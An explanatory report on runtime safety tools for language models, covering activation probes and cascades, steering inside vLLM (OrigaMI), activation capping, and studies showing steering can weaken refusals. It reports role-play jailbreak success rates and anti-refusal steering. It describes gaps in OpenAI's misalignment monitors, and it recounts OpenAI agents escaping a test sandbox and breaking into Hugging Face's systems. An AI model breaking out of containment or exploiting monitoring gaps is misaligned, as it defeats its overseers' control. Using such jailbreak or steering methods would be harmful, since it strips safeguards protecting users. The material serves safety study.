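Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade with two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to a language model only if the score is in between. A high probe score is therefore enough to flag a prompt, whereas in Anthropic's system it only sends the exchange to a second classifier.

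With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. One reported setting passes 8% of prompts to Flash. If those prompts were average in length, they would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, so the one-fiftieth figure probably reflects shorter prompts or a setting that passes on fewer of them. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong. The error bars for most settings overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

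### Training a probe and keeping it working

Training on long prompts cut the attention probe's miss rate on them from 87.88% to 1.34%, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. A probe needs the activation vector of every token. If each vector has 4,096 entries of two bytes, one layer's activations for a million tokens take about 8 GB, and three thousand such prompts would take about 25 TB. Google's accelerator chips couldn't hold the whole training set in memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. The rolling-window probe, trained only on short prompts, came close to the combined error of the attention probe trained on long ones.

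Short prompts take so little compute that the researchers could train many probes. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data, which lowered the combined error by 0.8 percentage points on average. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 designs. Its best design was no better than the rolling-window probe, within the margin of error.

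The developer has to repeat some of this work when the model changes, because a probe is fitted to one model's activations. Suppose a model's activation vectors have two entries, and a probe computes twice the first entry minus 1. A harmful prompt that produces (1.5, 0) scores 2. Now suppose a second model is identical except that the two entries are swapped throughout, in the matrices as well as the activations. It gives the same replies, but the harmful prompt now produces (0, 1.5), and the old probe scores it −1.

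Two separately trained models differ in far more complicated ways, so a new version of Gemini would need a new probe. Google could reuse the labelled prompts, but it would have to run them through the new model, fit the probe to the new activations and choose the threshold again. After a small update the old probe might still work, but Google would have to test it.

The same applies to a company that downloads an open-weight model and wants to run it with a probe. It can train one, as Kramár and colleagues did for Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models, using public data about subjects such as ethics and news. Their test data resembled the training data, and the ordinary attention probe did about as well as any other. But if the company later fine-tunes the model, it can't assume that its probe, or one that came with the download, still works. A probe that passed its tests on short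 prompts may also fail on long ones.

### Probes inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring for model misbehaviour, followed by a model that reviews activity and two stages of automated investigation. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI set the probes to flag too much rather than too little, and it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains that it does this because it is still assessing whether probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. If the probes missed one kind completely, the random sample would have about a 64% chance of including at least one of 20 independent episodes. NDTV Profit also reports that the most advanced reinforcement learning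 runs (training by trial and reward) and employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Diario TI reports OpenAI's admission that its misalignment monitors weren't running on those tests.

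## OrigaMI: reading and changing activations in a batched serving engine

Anthropic and Google both found that probes add little overhead to a request, but they ran them on private serving software. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) gives a more detailed public account of how such tools fit into a server. The paper presents OrigaMI, an extension of the open-source serving engine vLLM, and times ten tools that read or change a model's activations. Nine of the tools, run one at a time, reduced the server's token throughput by 1.84% on average. Older research software more than doubled the time per token when it steered a single layer.

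### Why the arithmetic costs almost nothing

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and activation vectors of 8,192 entries, and the server processes 256 tokens. Adding a steering vector after one layer takes

8,192 × 256 ≈ 2.1 million additions

The forward pass, one run of those tokens through all the layers, takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token:

2 × 70 × 10⁹ × 256 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹³ operations

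That is about 17 million times as many. Even if the developer steers every layer of an 80-layer model, the forward pass takes over 200,000 times as many operations as the steering.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, which changes at most 100 activation values, with a common one that changes 4,096. Its method got higher average accuracy on reasoning and math questions, so changing fewer values may well steer better. But skipping 4,000 additions wouldn't noticeably speed up a server.

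Reading the steering vector from memory also adds very little time. A GPU has to read the model's weights from memory at every step, and with few requests this often takes much longer than the arithmetic (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026, *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*). At two bytes per number, the 70 billion weights take up 140 GB, while the steering vector takes up 16 KB.

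Interventions add overhead mainly when they disrupt the techniques that make serving engines fast. Each technique relies on some regularity in the forward pass, which an intervention can break.

### How OrigaMI describes a tool

Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 published methods and found that four choices describe how each one connects to a model: whether the method reads or changes activations, what triggers it, which layers it acts on, and where in each layer it acts.

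Their main example steers a model toward refusing, but only on certain inputs. After layer 12, the tool compares the activation h with a condition vector c using cosine similarity:

cos(h, c) = h·c / (|h| |c|)

If the cosine similarity between the activation and a vector c is above a threshold, the tool adds a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23. For example, with c = (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 0.5, the activation (2, 1) has a similarity of about 0.89, so the tool adds the refusal vector. The activation (−1, 0.5) has a similarity of about −0.18, so the tool does nothing.

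The developer writes this in eight lines of code. Before the server starts, OrigaMI's compiler inserts the operations into vLLM's code for running the model. The result of the test at layer 12 stays in the GPU's memory, where later layers can use it during the same pass. The tool therefore acts before the model produces its next token, without stopping the reply.

### Requests that share a batch

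Servers process requests in batches so that they can read the weights from memory once and use them for every request in the batch. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives timings for a seven-billion-weight model on an H100, a fast Nvidia GPU. One step took 11.78 ms with one request and 14.75 ms with four, so the GPU produced 3.2 times as many tokens per second with four.

With continuous batching, the server changes the batch after every step. Requests that have finished leave, and new ones take their places. vLLM puts the activations of all the tokens in a batch into one matrix, with a row for each token. For example, the server may be reading customer A's 500-token prompt while it writes one more token for B and one for C, so the matrix has 502 rows. If only B's request needs steering, the program should change only row 501. In general, it has to compute

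h′_i = h_i + m_i·αv

where m_i is 1 if row i belongs to a request that needs steering and 0 otherwise. A simple hook (code that a developer attaches to a layer) that adds αv to the whole matrix would steer all three customers' replies.

OrigaMI keeps requests that need different interventions in the same batch. Running them separately would be slower. On the H100, four steps with one request each would take about 47 ms, compared with 14.75 ms for one step with all four. OrigaMI stores one bit for each combination of request and tool and updates the bits at every step. Each tool uses them to find the rows it should act on. Blum and colleagues checked that requests in the same batch could use different tools, but didn't report a separate timing for this case.

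### CUDA graphs replay a fixed sequence

A GPU runs a forward pass as a long sequence of small programs called kernels. Normally the CPU launches each kernel, which can leave the GPU waiting. A CUDA graph avoids this by recording the whole sequence once and replaying it. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) describes how vLLM records these graphs at startup by running a dummy pass for each batch size it will use.

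Every replay uses the same kernels and memory addresses. A hook written in ordinary Python runs on the CPU, so it doesn't run during the replay. The developer can turn the graph off, split it around the hook, or record the intervention in the graph.

Blum and colleagues measured all three approaches on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. NNsight and TransformerLens, two research libraries that work without CUDA graphs, increased the average time between tokens by 154% and 443%, respectively, when they steered one layer. OrigaMI, which records the steering in the CUDA graph, increased it by 1.2%.

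The OrigaMI paper also tested EasySteer, a steering extension for vLLM. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) had reported in *EasySteer* that it was 10.8 to 22.3 times faster than earlier steering software. Compared with vLLM without steering, EasySteer's mode without graphs increased the time between tokens by 148% to 510%, depending on the tool, and splitting the graph increased it by up to 68%. When EasySteer recorded simple steering inside the graph, it was about as fast as OrigaMI, but this mode can't run probes or conditional steering.

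Launching every kernel from the CPU, which Blum and colleagues blame for the slow results, is probably only part of the explanation. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, running without a graph increased the time per step from 11.78 to 14.83 ms on the H100, or 26%, and from 62.50 to 64.48 ms on a slower L4 GPU, or 3%. The two sets of tests used different models and hardware, but 26% is far below 154%. Much of the remaining delay may come from other Python code that the steering software runs at each step.

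### Values the engine doesn't keep

Some tools need attention scores, which measure how much a token draws on each earlier token. For a prompt of 16,000 tokens, each attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer) would need a table of 256 million scores. FlashAttention, which vLLM uses by default, computes the scores in blocks and discards them as it goes. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026) reports the same obstacle in models that control robots, where a method for dropping unimportant parts of an image needed attention scores and so had to run on a version of attention without this optimization.

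OrigaMI replaces FlashAttention with a modified kernel, FlashInspect, which keeps only attention scores above a threshold. The final scores for one token add up to 1, so at most ten can reach a threshold of 0.1. The kernel can't compute the final scores until it reaches the last block, but a score's share of the running total can only fall as more blocks arrive, so a score that is below the threshold will stay below it.

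Suppose the first block has unscaled scores of 4 and 1, and the second has 12 and 3. After the first block, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the kernel keeps both. After the second block, the total is 20 and the four shares are 0.2, 0.05, 0.6 and 0.15, so the kernel drops the score with the 0.05 share. It can't have missed a score that belongs in the final list, because any share above 0.1 at the end was also above 0.1 when the kernel first computed it.

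With prompts of 16,000 tokens and replies of 2,000, FlashInspect increased the time between tokens by 4.9% and reduced throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, by 5.2%. Computing the scores a second time increased the time between tokens by 22.7% and reduced throughput by 19.9%.

Steering vectors and ordinary probes work on the residual stream, so they don't need attention scores. But vLLM keeps the residual stream in two parts, according to *VERS* (2026), and a steering hook has to edit their sum. Suppose vLLM stores the activation (2, 1) as (1.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.8). A probe in the direction (0.6, 0.8) should give 2.0, but it gives 1.06 if it reads only the first part. A clamp that reads only the first part would be wrong for the same reason. A fixed vector can be added to either part, since the sum is the same.

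vLLM also combines some neighbouring operations into single kernels to save time. A tool that needs a value from the middle of such a kernel forces the engine to split it. OrigaMI has this problem too, and doesn't yet restore the faster kernel when the tool is inactive. Blum and colleagues call the penalty localized but don't give a separate figure for it.

### Reusing a prompt that the server has already read

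For each token it processes, the server stores vectors called keys and values in the KV cache, and the attention step uses them when it processes later tokens. If many requests begin with the same text, such as a developer's standing instructions, prefix caching lets the server compute that part of the cache once and share it across those requests.

Steering changes the activations that go into later layers, and therefore the keys and values those layers produce. If a server shared a steered cache with an unsteered request, the steering would affect a reply it wasn't meant for. If a steered request reused an unsteered cache, the model would have processed the cached prompt without steering.

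The server can keep a separate cache for each setting. If 1,000 requests share a prefix of 2,000 tokens, using two settings means the server processes that prefix twice, or 4,000 tokens instead of 2,000, which adds little work. If every request has its own steering vector, the server has to process 2 million tokens. These estimates follow from how the cache works; Blum and colleagues didn't measure the extra processing. OrigaMI can't yet apply different tools to requests that share a cached prefix.

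A probe doesn't change the cache, but caching still affects it. When the server reuses a prefix, it skips the computation for those tokens, so there are no activations to read. The server must save whatever the probe needs from the first pass. For Google's rolling-window probe, this would be the highest score so far and the values and attention weights of the last nine tokens. These take almost no space, but if a developer forgot to save them, the probe's score would leave out the earlier part of the conversation.

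*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to steer a model with less computation by changing its cache once. The method alters the stored keys and values of one token near the end of the prompt, and the model then generates the reply normally. Later tokens draw on the altered entries, so the program doesn't have to intervene again. In principle, a server could still share the cache for everything before the altered token. The paper uses the method to make models reason step by step, so it may not work as well for preventing harmful replies.

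### Drafts from a model without steering

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a smaller draft model guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass. The program keeps the guesses before the first one the large model rejects and takes one more token from the large model.

Steering only the large model makes the two models disagree more often. If p(x) is the probability that the large model gives token x and q(x) is the draft model's, the standard method accepts a guess with probability

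a = Σ_x min(p(x), q(x))

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The draft model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the large model without steering gives 0.9 and 0.1. Then a = 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. If steering changes the large model's probabilities to 0.5 and 0.5, a falls to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

If the draft model guesses k tokens at a time, and each has the same chance of acceptance, the average number of tokens per pass of the large model is

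(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With four guesses, the large model produces on average 4.10 tokens per pass when a is 0.9 and 2.77 when a is 0.7, about a third fewer. The user gets the text more slowly, but the steering still works because the method accepts guesses in a way that gives the final text the large model's own probabilities.

These numbers are invented, and Blum and colleagues report no tests with a draft model. The effect could also differ with newer designs. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) describes EAGLE-3, a form of speculative decoding that uses the large model's internal features, and later work that trains draft models on those features. A draft model trained on steered activations might still predict the steered model's tokens well. A probe causes less trouble because it doesn't change the probabilities, though the program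 has to discard the probe's scores for rejected tokens.

### Stopping before the text reaches the user

A probe computes its score on the GPU, but the scheduler that ends a request runs on the CPU. OrigaMI copies probe scores to the CPU between forward passes, when vLLM already exchanges data with the GPU. A score is only a few bytes, so copying it is fast, but it may still arrive too late.

The scheduler often prepares the next batch while the GPU is working on the current one. Schwethelm and colleagues explain that it usually does this as if no reply were about to end. If the model then produces an end-of-reply token, the scheduler detects it one step late and the GPU generates one unnecessary token. A stop triggered by a probe could be late in the same way.

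Generating one extra token wastes very little compute, but a harmful token shouldn't reach the user. The server can prevent this by holding back the newest token until its score arrives, which would delay the output by about 10 ms if each token takes 10 ms. If the probe instead passes the reply to a second classifier that takes 200 ms, the model could write 20 more tokens in the meantime. The server can hold back those tokens too, pause the reply, or let the user see them.

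This too is an inference from how the scheduler works. Blum and colleagues timed a probe that detects false statements, but they report no test in which a probe ended a reply. Conditional steering avoids the deadline because it changes the activations before the model produces the token.

### OrigaMI's own tests

For their main test, Blum and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and Mistral-Large-Instruct, which has 123 billion weights. They ran Mistral-Large on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs and the others on two. In each run, they sent 250 requests as fast as the server could accept them, with prompts of 512 tokens and replies of 128. The baseline was ordinary vLLM with its usual optimizations, including CUDA graphs. For each setting, they discarded three warm-up runs and averaged the next seven.

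Steering every layer added the most overhead of the nine tools in this test, and a probe on one layer added among the least. Some tools made Qwen slightly faster, which the researchers traced to a change in how data was aligned in memory. An overhead of 1% or 2% is therefore about the same size as the accidental effects of rearranging a program.

The slowdowns add up when a server runs several tools. OrigaMI reports that throughput with six tools active on Llama is 9.7% below ordinary vLLM, but its token counts, 6,815 and 7,435 per second, differ by only 8.3%. Depending on which figure is right, an operator would need 9% to 11% more GPUs to handle the same traffic.

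The tenth tool was a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features. It only reads activations, but it needs large matrix multiplications and a lot of memory. Running it on one layer increased the time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, depending on the model, and running it on five layers increased it by 13.5% to 42.8%.

Sparse autoencoders also take memory from the KV cache, so the server can handle fewer requests at once. Five of them running on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct took up 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs. Switching them off increased request throughput by 12%. OrigaMI then returned their memory to the cache, which increased throughput by a further 20% and let the server handle about 50 requests at once instead of 35.

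OrigaMI's developers ran all these tests themselves, including those of competing software, though they report that EasySteer's fastest mode matches theirs. For models without published steering vectors they used random ones, which is reasonable for measuring speed but doesn't test whether the steering works. They also fixed the length of replies, so the results leave out the extra time needed when steering makes a model write more. In Belitsky and colleagues' tests, cache steering increased Llama-3.1-8B's average reply from 156 to 297 tokens, which would take nearly twice as long even at the same speed per token.

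### Why the published delays differ

Belitsky and colleagues measured about 10 ms per token without steering and 15 ms with ordinary activation steering, running one request at a time on one H100. The gap was wider with 16 requests. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, captured the activations of one layer of Qwen2.5-7B and found no measurable delay for one request and a 0.067% delay for eight. A forward pass for one request took about 26 ms.

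| Test | What the software did | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Gao | Captured one layer | None measurable for one request, 0.067% for eight |
| Blum and colleagues, OrigaMI | Steered one layer inside the CUDA graph | 1.2% |
| Blum and colleagues, FlashInspect | Read attention scores in long prompts | 4.9% |
| Belitsky and colleagues | Steered at every token with a Python library | About 50% |
| Blum and colleagues, NNsight | Steered one layer without a CUDA graph | 154% |
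| Blum and colleagues, TransformerLens | Steered one layer without a CUDA graph | 443% |

Gao timed only the capture, leaving out the probe's calculation, any change to the activations and any decision to stop. Belitsky and colleagues timed a complete steering method, using the general-purpose Hugging Face transformers library and a separate steering package. A single vector addition takes far less than 5 ms on an H100, so nearly all of the extra time must come from the software around it. The baselines also differ. An extra 5 ms adds 50% to a 10 ms step but only 19% to a 26 ms one.

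A hook that forces the engine to run without its CUDA graph slows the server, even if it only reads activations. NNsight and TransformerLens increased the time between tokens by at least 154% in every test of single-layer and all-layer tools, for both steering and probing. Gao's result therefore doesn't show that a hook would leave vLLM's speed unchanged.

The difference between reading and changing activations matters more after the operation. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which presents an IBM plug-in for vLLM, calls reading "passive programming" and changing "active programming". In passive use, the plug-in saves activations without altering the model's reply, so the cached prefix stays valid for other requests and a draft model's guesses are as good as before. Changing activations can affect both the cache's validity and the quality of the guesses.

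A probe also isn't a good safeguard just because it takes little compute to run. Gao tested probes on an AI agent that had read text containing planted instructions. One probe ranked attempts in which the agent obeyed the instructions above safe ones about 92% of the time. But at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

### Switching the tools off

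vLLM normally has to restart and record its CUDA graphs again to add or remove a tool. This took 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and 60 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter model, and the server couldn't answer requests during the restart. OrigaMI can disable a tool's kernels inside the existing graph. Blum and colleagues say this takes microseconds, but they also call it about a thousand times faster than a restart, which would be closer to 28 ms for Llama-3.1-8B.

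With all six tools installed but switched off, the OrigaMI server ran as fast as ordinary vLLM, so an operator can keep several tools in place and turn them on only when needed. Without any steering, OrigaMI also produced exactly the same tokens as vLLM.

Safeguards use a little computing time, so even a company that runs downloaded weights for harmless purposes has a small reason not to add them. A company that wants a probe could probably accept a 1% or 2% slowdown, but few would use software that cuts their servers' output by more than half.

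## Activation capping: a runtime clamp tested on downloadable models

OrigaMI's tests measured the overhead of changing activations on a server, but did not show whether the change makes a model safer. In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programs tested activation capping, a clamp meant to make a model safer by keeping it close to its usual helpful character. They tried it on Llama and Qwen, which anyone can download and run without the clamp.

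### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3 Sonnet online that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. It was an early clamp that the public could try, and it had nothing to do with safety. Anthropic's researchers had found a feature, a pattern of activations that appears when the model processes text about the bridge or a picture of it, and increased its strength. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would suggest spending $10 on the bridge toll, and its love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When the programmer Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison, 2024, *Golden Gate Claude*).

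If a feature has direction d and current strength f, a program can hold it at strength F by computing

h′ = h + (F − f)d

Suppose F is 10. For a question about pocket money, f is probably 0, so the program adds 10d and the later layers receive activations like those for a text about the bridge. For a question about the bridge, f might be 8, so the program adds only 2d.

Anthropic stressed that the demo used neither a hidden prompt nor fine-tuning, and suggested that the same technique could adjust features related to dangerous code, crime or deception. It took the demo down after 24 hours, which required no retraining because the weights had never changed.

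### Finding the Assistant direction

Companies train a chat model to behave as an assistant, but it can also play other characters, such as a pirate or a ghost. Sometimes it slips out of the assistant character without being asked to, which the researchers call persona drift. To detect this, they needed a direction in the model's activations that separates the assistant from the other characters.

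They listed 275 characters and had three open-weight models play each one: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each character got five different instructions and 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, which makes 1,200 answers. A separate language model judged whether the answers were in character. The researchers dropped characters with fewer than ten usable answers and averaged the activations over the rest, which gave a vector for each character. They did the same for the model answering as itself. At each layer, the Assistant Axis is

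(average for the assistant) − (average of the character vectors)

Suppose the assistant's average is (4, 5), and two characters have vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2). The characters' average is (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 4), and dividing that by its length of 5 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The assistant's projection on v is 6.4, while the characters' projections are 1.2 and 1.6.

The researchers also found the direction along which the character vectors differ most, without labeling which one was the assistant. In all three models this direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and leviathans, to reviewers and consultants. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71. So the axis probably reflects a real pattern in how these models represent characters.

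To test whether the axis affects safety, the researchers used 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play someone who would help with a harmful request. The jailbreaks produced harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of questions without a jailbreak. Steering toward the assistant end made harmful replies much rarer. The models usually gave a harmless answer and seldom refused outright.

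### Choosing the limit and the layers

Constant steering affects every reply, including those that were already fine. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary of the research, warns that this could hurt the model's abilities and presents capping as a lighter alternative. Despite its name, the cap sets a lower limit, τ, on the projection.

The researchers chose the floor, τ, from the projections of 912,000 sample replies, some from the assistant and some from other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and ability. They note that this is close to the average for assistant replies. If assistant replies are spread evenly around that average, the cap would raise the projections of about half of them.

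The percentile is puzzling because the assistant should be near the top of the range. The paper also calls a cap at the 1st percentile "stricter" than one at the 25th, though a floor at the 1st percentile would be looser. Both would make sense if the researchers counted percentiles down from the assistant end.

They also searched for the best layers, trying blocks of 4, 8 or 16 adjacent layers in Qwen and 8, 16 or 24 in Llama. The best block was layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, both roughly in the last third of the model.

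### What capping did to replies

With these settings, capping reduced harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Anthropic gives the reduction as roughly 50%, without explaining the difference. Scores showed no overall loss on four tests, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, school math and emotional intelligence, and some rose slightly.

Before capping, 65.3% to 88.5% of the jailbreaks worked, so a 60% reduction would still leave 26% to 35% working. The 60% figure may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the settings based on results from these same jailbreaks and ability tests. None of the four ability tests involves fiction or role-play, where keeping a model in its assistant character seems most likely to hurt performance.

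The researchers also studied drift in simulated conversations, with another language model playing the user. Requests for help with code kept the models near the assistant end, while conversations about personal distress or the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a user who hinted at suicide. When the researchers replayed the same messages with the cap on, Llama identified the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. Capping also stopped Qwen from feeding a user's delusions. These are only a few conversations, and the user's messages stayed the same in the replay, so we can't tell how a real person would have responded to the better replies.

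The axis measures distance from the assistant, which is only loosely related to harm. When the researchers asked Qwen harmful questions while it played a character, the angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Across all characters, the correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful replies was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52.

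A limit that works in English may also fail in other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tested the published Qwen limits and found that they don't transfer. Suppose the English floor is 2.0. If ordinary replies in another language have a projection of 1.2, the cap alters nearly all of them. If they have a projection of 3.0, the model can drift a long way before the cap takes effect. A developer would have to measure the projections again for each language.

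Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no frontier models and no reasoning models. They describe getting capping ready for real products as an open challenge.

### Putting the clamp in the download

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the inside of language models, hosts a demo where visitors can chat with a capped and an uncapped model. The researchers also published their code, so a company that wants the cap can add it to its own server. It is harder for a developer to make every downloader use the cap, because whoever holds the weights chooses the program that runs them. The developer could try to make the cap part of the model itself.

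This is easy for a steering vector. A layer's feed-forward step ends by multiplying a vector x by a matrix W, and in some models it then adds a fixed list of numbers called a bias:

output = Wx + b

Replacing b with b + αv adds the steering vector to every output, exactly as the serving code would have. For example, with v = (0.6, 0.8), α = 1.5 and a bias of (0.1, 0), the new bias is (1.0, 1.2). Llama's feed-forward steps normally have no bias, so the developer would need to switch one on in the configuration file or change the model code.

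The developer can also build the removal of a direction into the matrices, but not a floor. A floor changes some activations and leaves others alone, and no matrix can do that by itself. Another way to write the floor's formula is

h′ = h + v·max(0, τ − h·v)

This has the form of a ReLU, a standard neural network unit that outputs its input if it's positive and 0 otherwise. If the floor is 2.0 and h = (0.4, 1.2), the projection is 1.2 and the unit outputs 0.8. The program then adds 0.8v = (0.48, 0.64) to h and gets (0.88, 1.84), whose projection is 2.0. For h = (2, 1), whose projection is already 2.0, the unit outputs 0.

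Adding one more unit to the thousands in a feed-forward step wouldn't work as intended in a current model, because the program rescales each activation vector to a standard size before that step reads it. For example, the vectors (0.4, 1.2) and (0.8, 2.4) have projections of 1.2 and 2.4, so only the first needs raising. After rescaling they are identical, so the unit would give the same output for both.

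Llama and Qwen also use gated layers, in which each unit multiplies two numbers and its output curves smoothly instead of changing slope abruptly. Such a unit could approximate a floor, but it usually has no bias to store τ.

The unit would also act too early, because the cap is meant to check the running sum after the feed-forward step has added its output, and a unit inside that step can read only the earlier sum. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows why the position matters when a correction depends on the input. If the last matrix in the feed-forward step were all zeros, the step's output would be zero for every text, and so a correction that depended only on that output would never vary. A correction that read the whole sum still could. The position makes no difference for a fixed steering vector, since the total is the same either way.

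The developer would therefore usually add a separate operation after each capped layer and publish model code that runs it. For Llama 3.3 70B, whose activation vectors have 8,192 entries, the cap needs 16 directions and 16 limits:

16 × 8,192 + 16 = 131,088 numbers

The cap's numbers take up about 260 KB at two bytes each, compared with about 140 GB for the weights. Someone who loads the weights with the standard Llama code gets the model without the cap. A folded steering vector is harder to notice, but it is also a short list of numbers that the holder can leave out.

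### Steering while the model trains

Developers can also steer a model during training, so that the effect ends up throughout the weights. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a version of this, called preventative steering, in their 2025 work on persona vectors at Anthropic. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as flattering the user or making things up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, explains that adding a trait's vector during fine-tuning can prevent the model from picking up that trait.

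Adding a trait's vector during fine-tuning can reduce how much of that trait the model learns. Suppose a model's projection on the flattery direction, v, is 1, and the fine-tuning data contains flattering answers that would fit best with a projection of 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the missing 2, and the model stays flattering afterwards. If the training program adds 2v during each run, the activations already fit the data, so training changes the weights much less in that direction. When the developer stops adding the vector, the projection goes back to about 1.

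The finished model has no extra operation or bias for a downloader to leave out. Preventative steering is therefore a trained-in safeguard.

Preventative steering keeps one round of fine-tuning from teaching the model a trait, but unlike capping, it doesn't check the projection during later conversations, so a user might still move the model away from its assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* mentions training-time steering as an alternative to capping but leaves it for future research.

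*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that the original work checked whether models kept their abilities, but not whether they kept refusing harmful requests. It tests refusal on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, steering against flattery and made-up answers.

### Encrypted weights and locked hardware

A developer could enforce a runtime cap on someone else's machine only by controlling the program that runs the model there. Encryption and special hardware make this possible in principle.

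The developer would publish encrypted weights. The user's chip would need a protected area of memory that even the user can't read, and it would need to produce an attestation, a signed report of which software is running in that area. The developer's server would compare the report with the approved program, which includes the cap, and send the decryption key only if they matched. The chip would then decrypt the weights inside the protected memory. If the user deleted the cap from the program, the report would no longer match and the server wouldn't send the key.

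Some of the parts needed to protect published weights exist. Nvidia's data center GPUs have offered a mode with protected memory and attestation since the H100. But cloud companies mainly offer it to protect customers' data from whoever runs the machine. Protecting published weights from the chip's owner is harder, because the owner has physical access to the hardware and can spend as long as they like attacking it.

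Encryption without such hardware would protect the weights much less. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe Deep-Lock, which encrypts a model's individual weights so that only people with a key can modify it. They call this and other built-in protections promising but "early-stage and technically demanding". Encryption also protects the weights only from people without the key. Anyone who can decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer can also run them in any program.

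No major developer appears to have released a model that runs only on attested hardware. Such a model would not be open-weight in the usual sense. Özcan and colleagues define open-weight models as those whose weights people can download and freely modify, and encryption would prevent the modification. Their proposals for very capable models also restrict access, either by limiting downloads to approved researchers or by letting people use a model in an isolated environment without getting its weights. Encryption also can't protect models that are already public, such as the Llama and Qwen models in the capping tests.

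### When steering makes a model less safe

Steering can also weaken the refusals that a model learned in training. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested models that refused all 100 prompts in a harmful set. When they steered the models in random directions, which have no connection with safety, harmful replies rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. In one test with very strong steering, Llama 3.1 8B reached 18%.

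For the full set of prompts, the researchers pushed Llama's activations by three quarters of the length of its average activation vector. Across 1,000 random directions, an average of 4.6% of Llama's replies were harmful, but its score on a general knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point. A developer who tested only the model's abilities would probably have missed the harmful replies.

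A random push of this size turns a typical activation vector by about 37 degrees, but in a space of 4,096 dimensions it usually moves the vector by only about 1% of the vector's length along any one chosen direction. The push is therefore unlikely to work mainly by acting against a single "refusal" direction. When Korznikov and colleagues steered with meaningful features, the features that produced harmful replies also had almost no similarity to a known refusal direction. They think steering disrupts the middle layers, where the model determines whether to refuse.

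Steering with meaningful features weakened the model's refusals about as much as steering in random directions. One feature that made Llama answer in Portuguese also made it give a harmful answer to a request it had otherwise refused. Of 1,000 features, 817 made the model comply with at least one harmful request, and some of the worst had harmless-sounding labels such as "brand identity".

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied steering that a developer might use to make a product more useful. They made one vector to reduce refusals of harmless requests and another to make the model reply in JSON, a format that other software can read. Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1% with the first vector, and its share of valid JSON replies rose from 69% to 81% with the second.

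Both kinds of steering also made the models less safe. With the vector against refusals, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 38.5% of plainly worded harmful requests, up from 2%. This isn't very surprising, since the researchers made the vector by reversing a direction associated with refusing. JSON steering raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%, which is more worrying because a file format has no obvious connection with safety.

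The JSON method is also a clamp, since it measures the projection on the JSON direction and sets it to the average for prompts that ask for JSON. Clamps can therefore have these side effects too. The table shows how often three automated jailbreak methods succeeded against Llama 2 7B.

| Jailbreak method | Harmful requests tested | No steering | Steering against refusals | JSON clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
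| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
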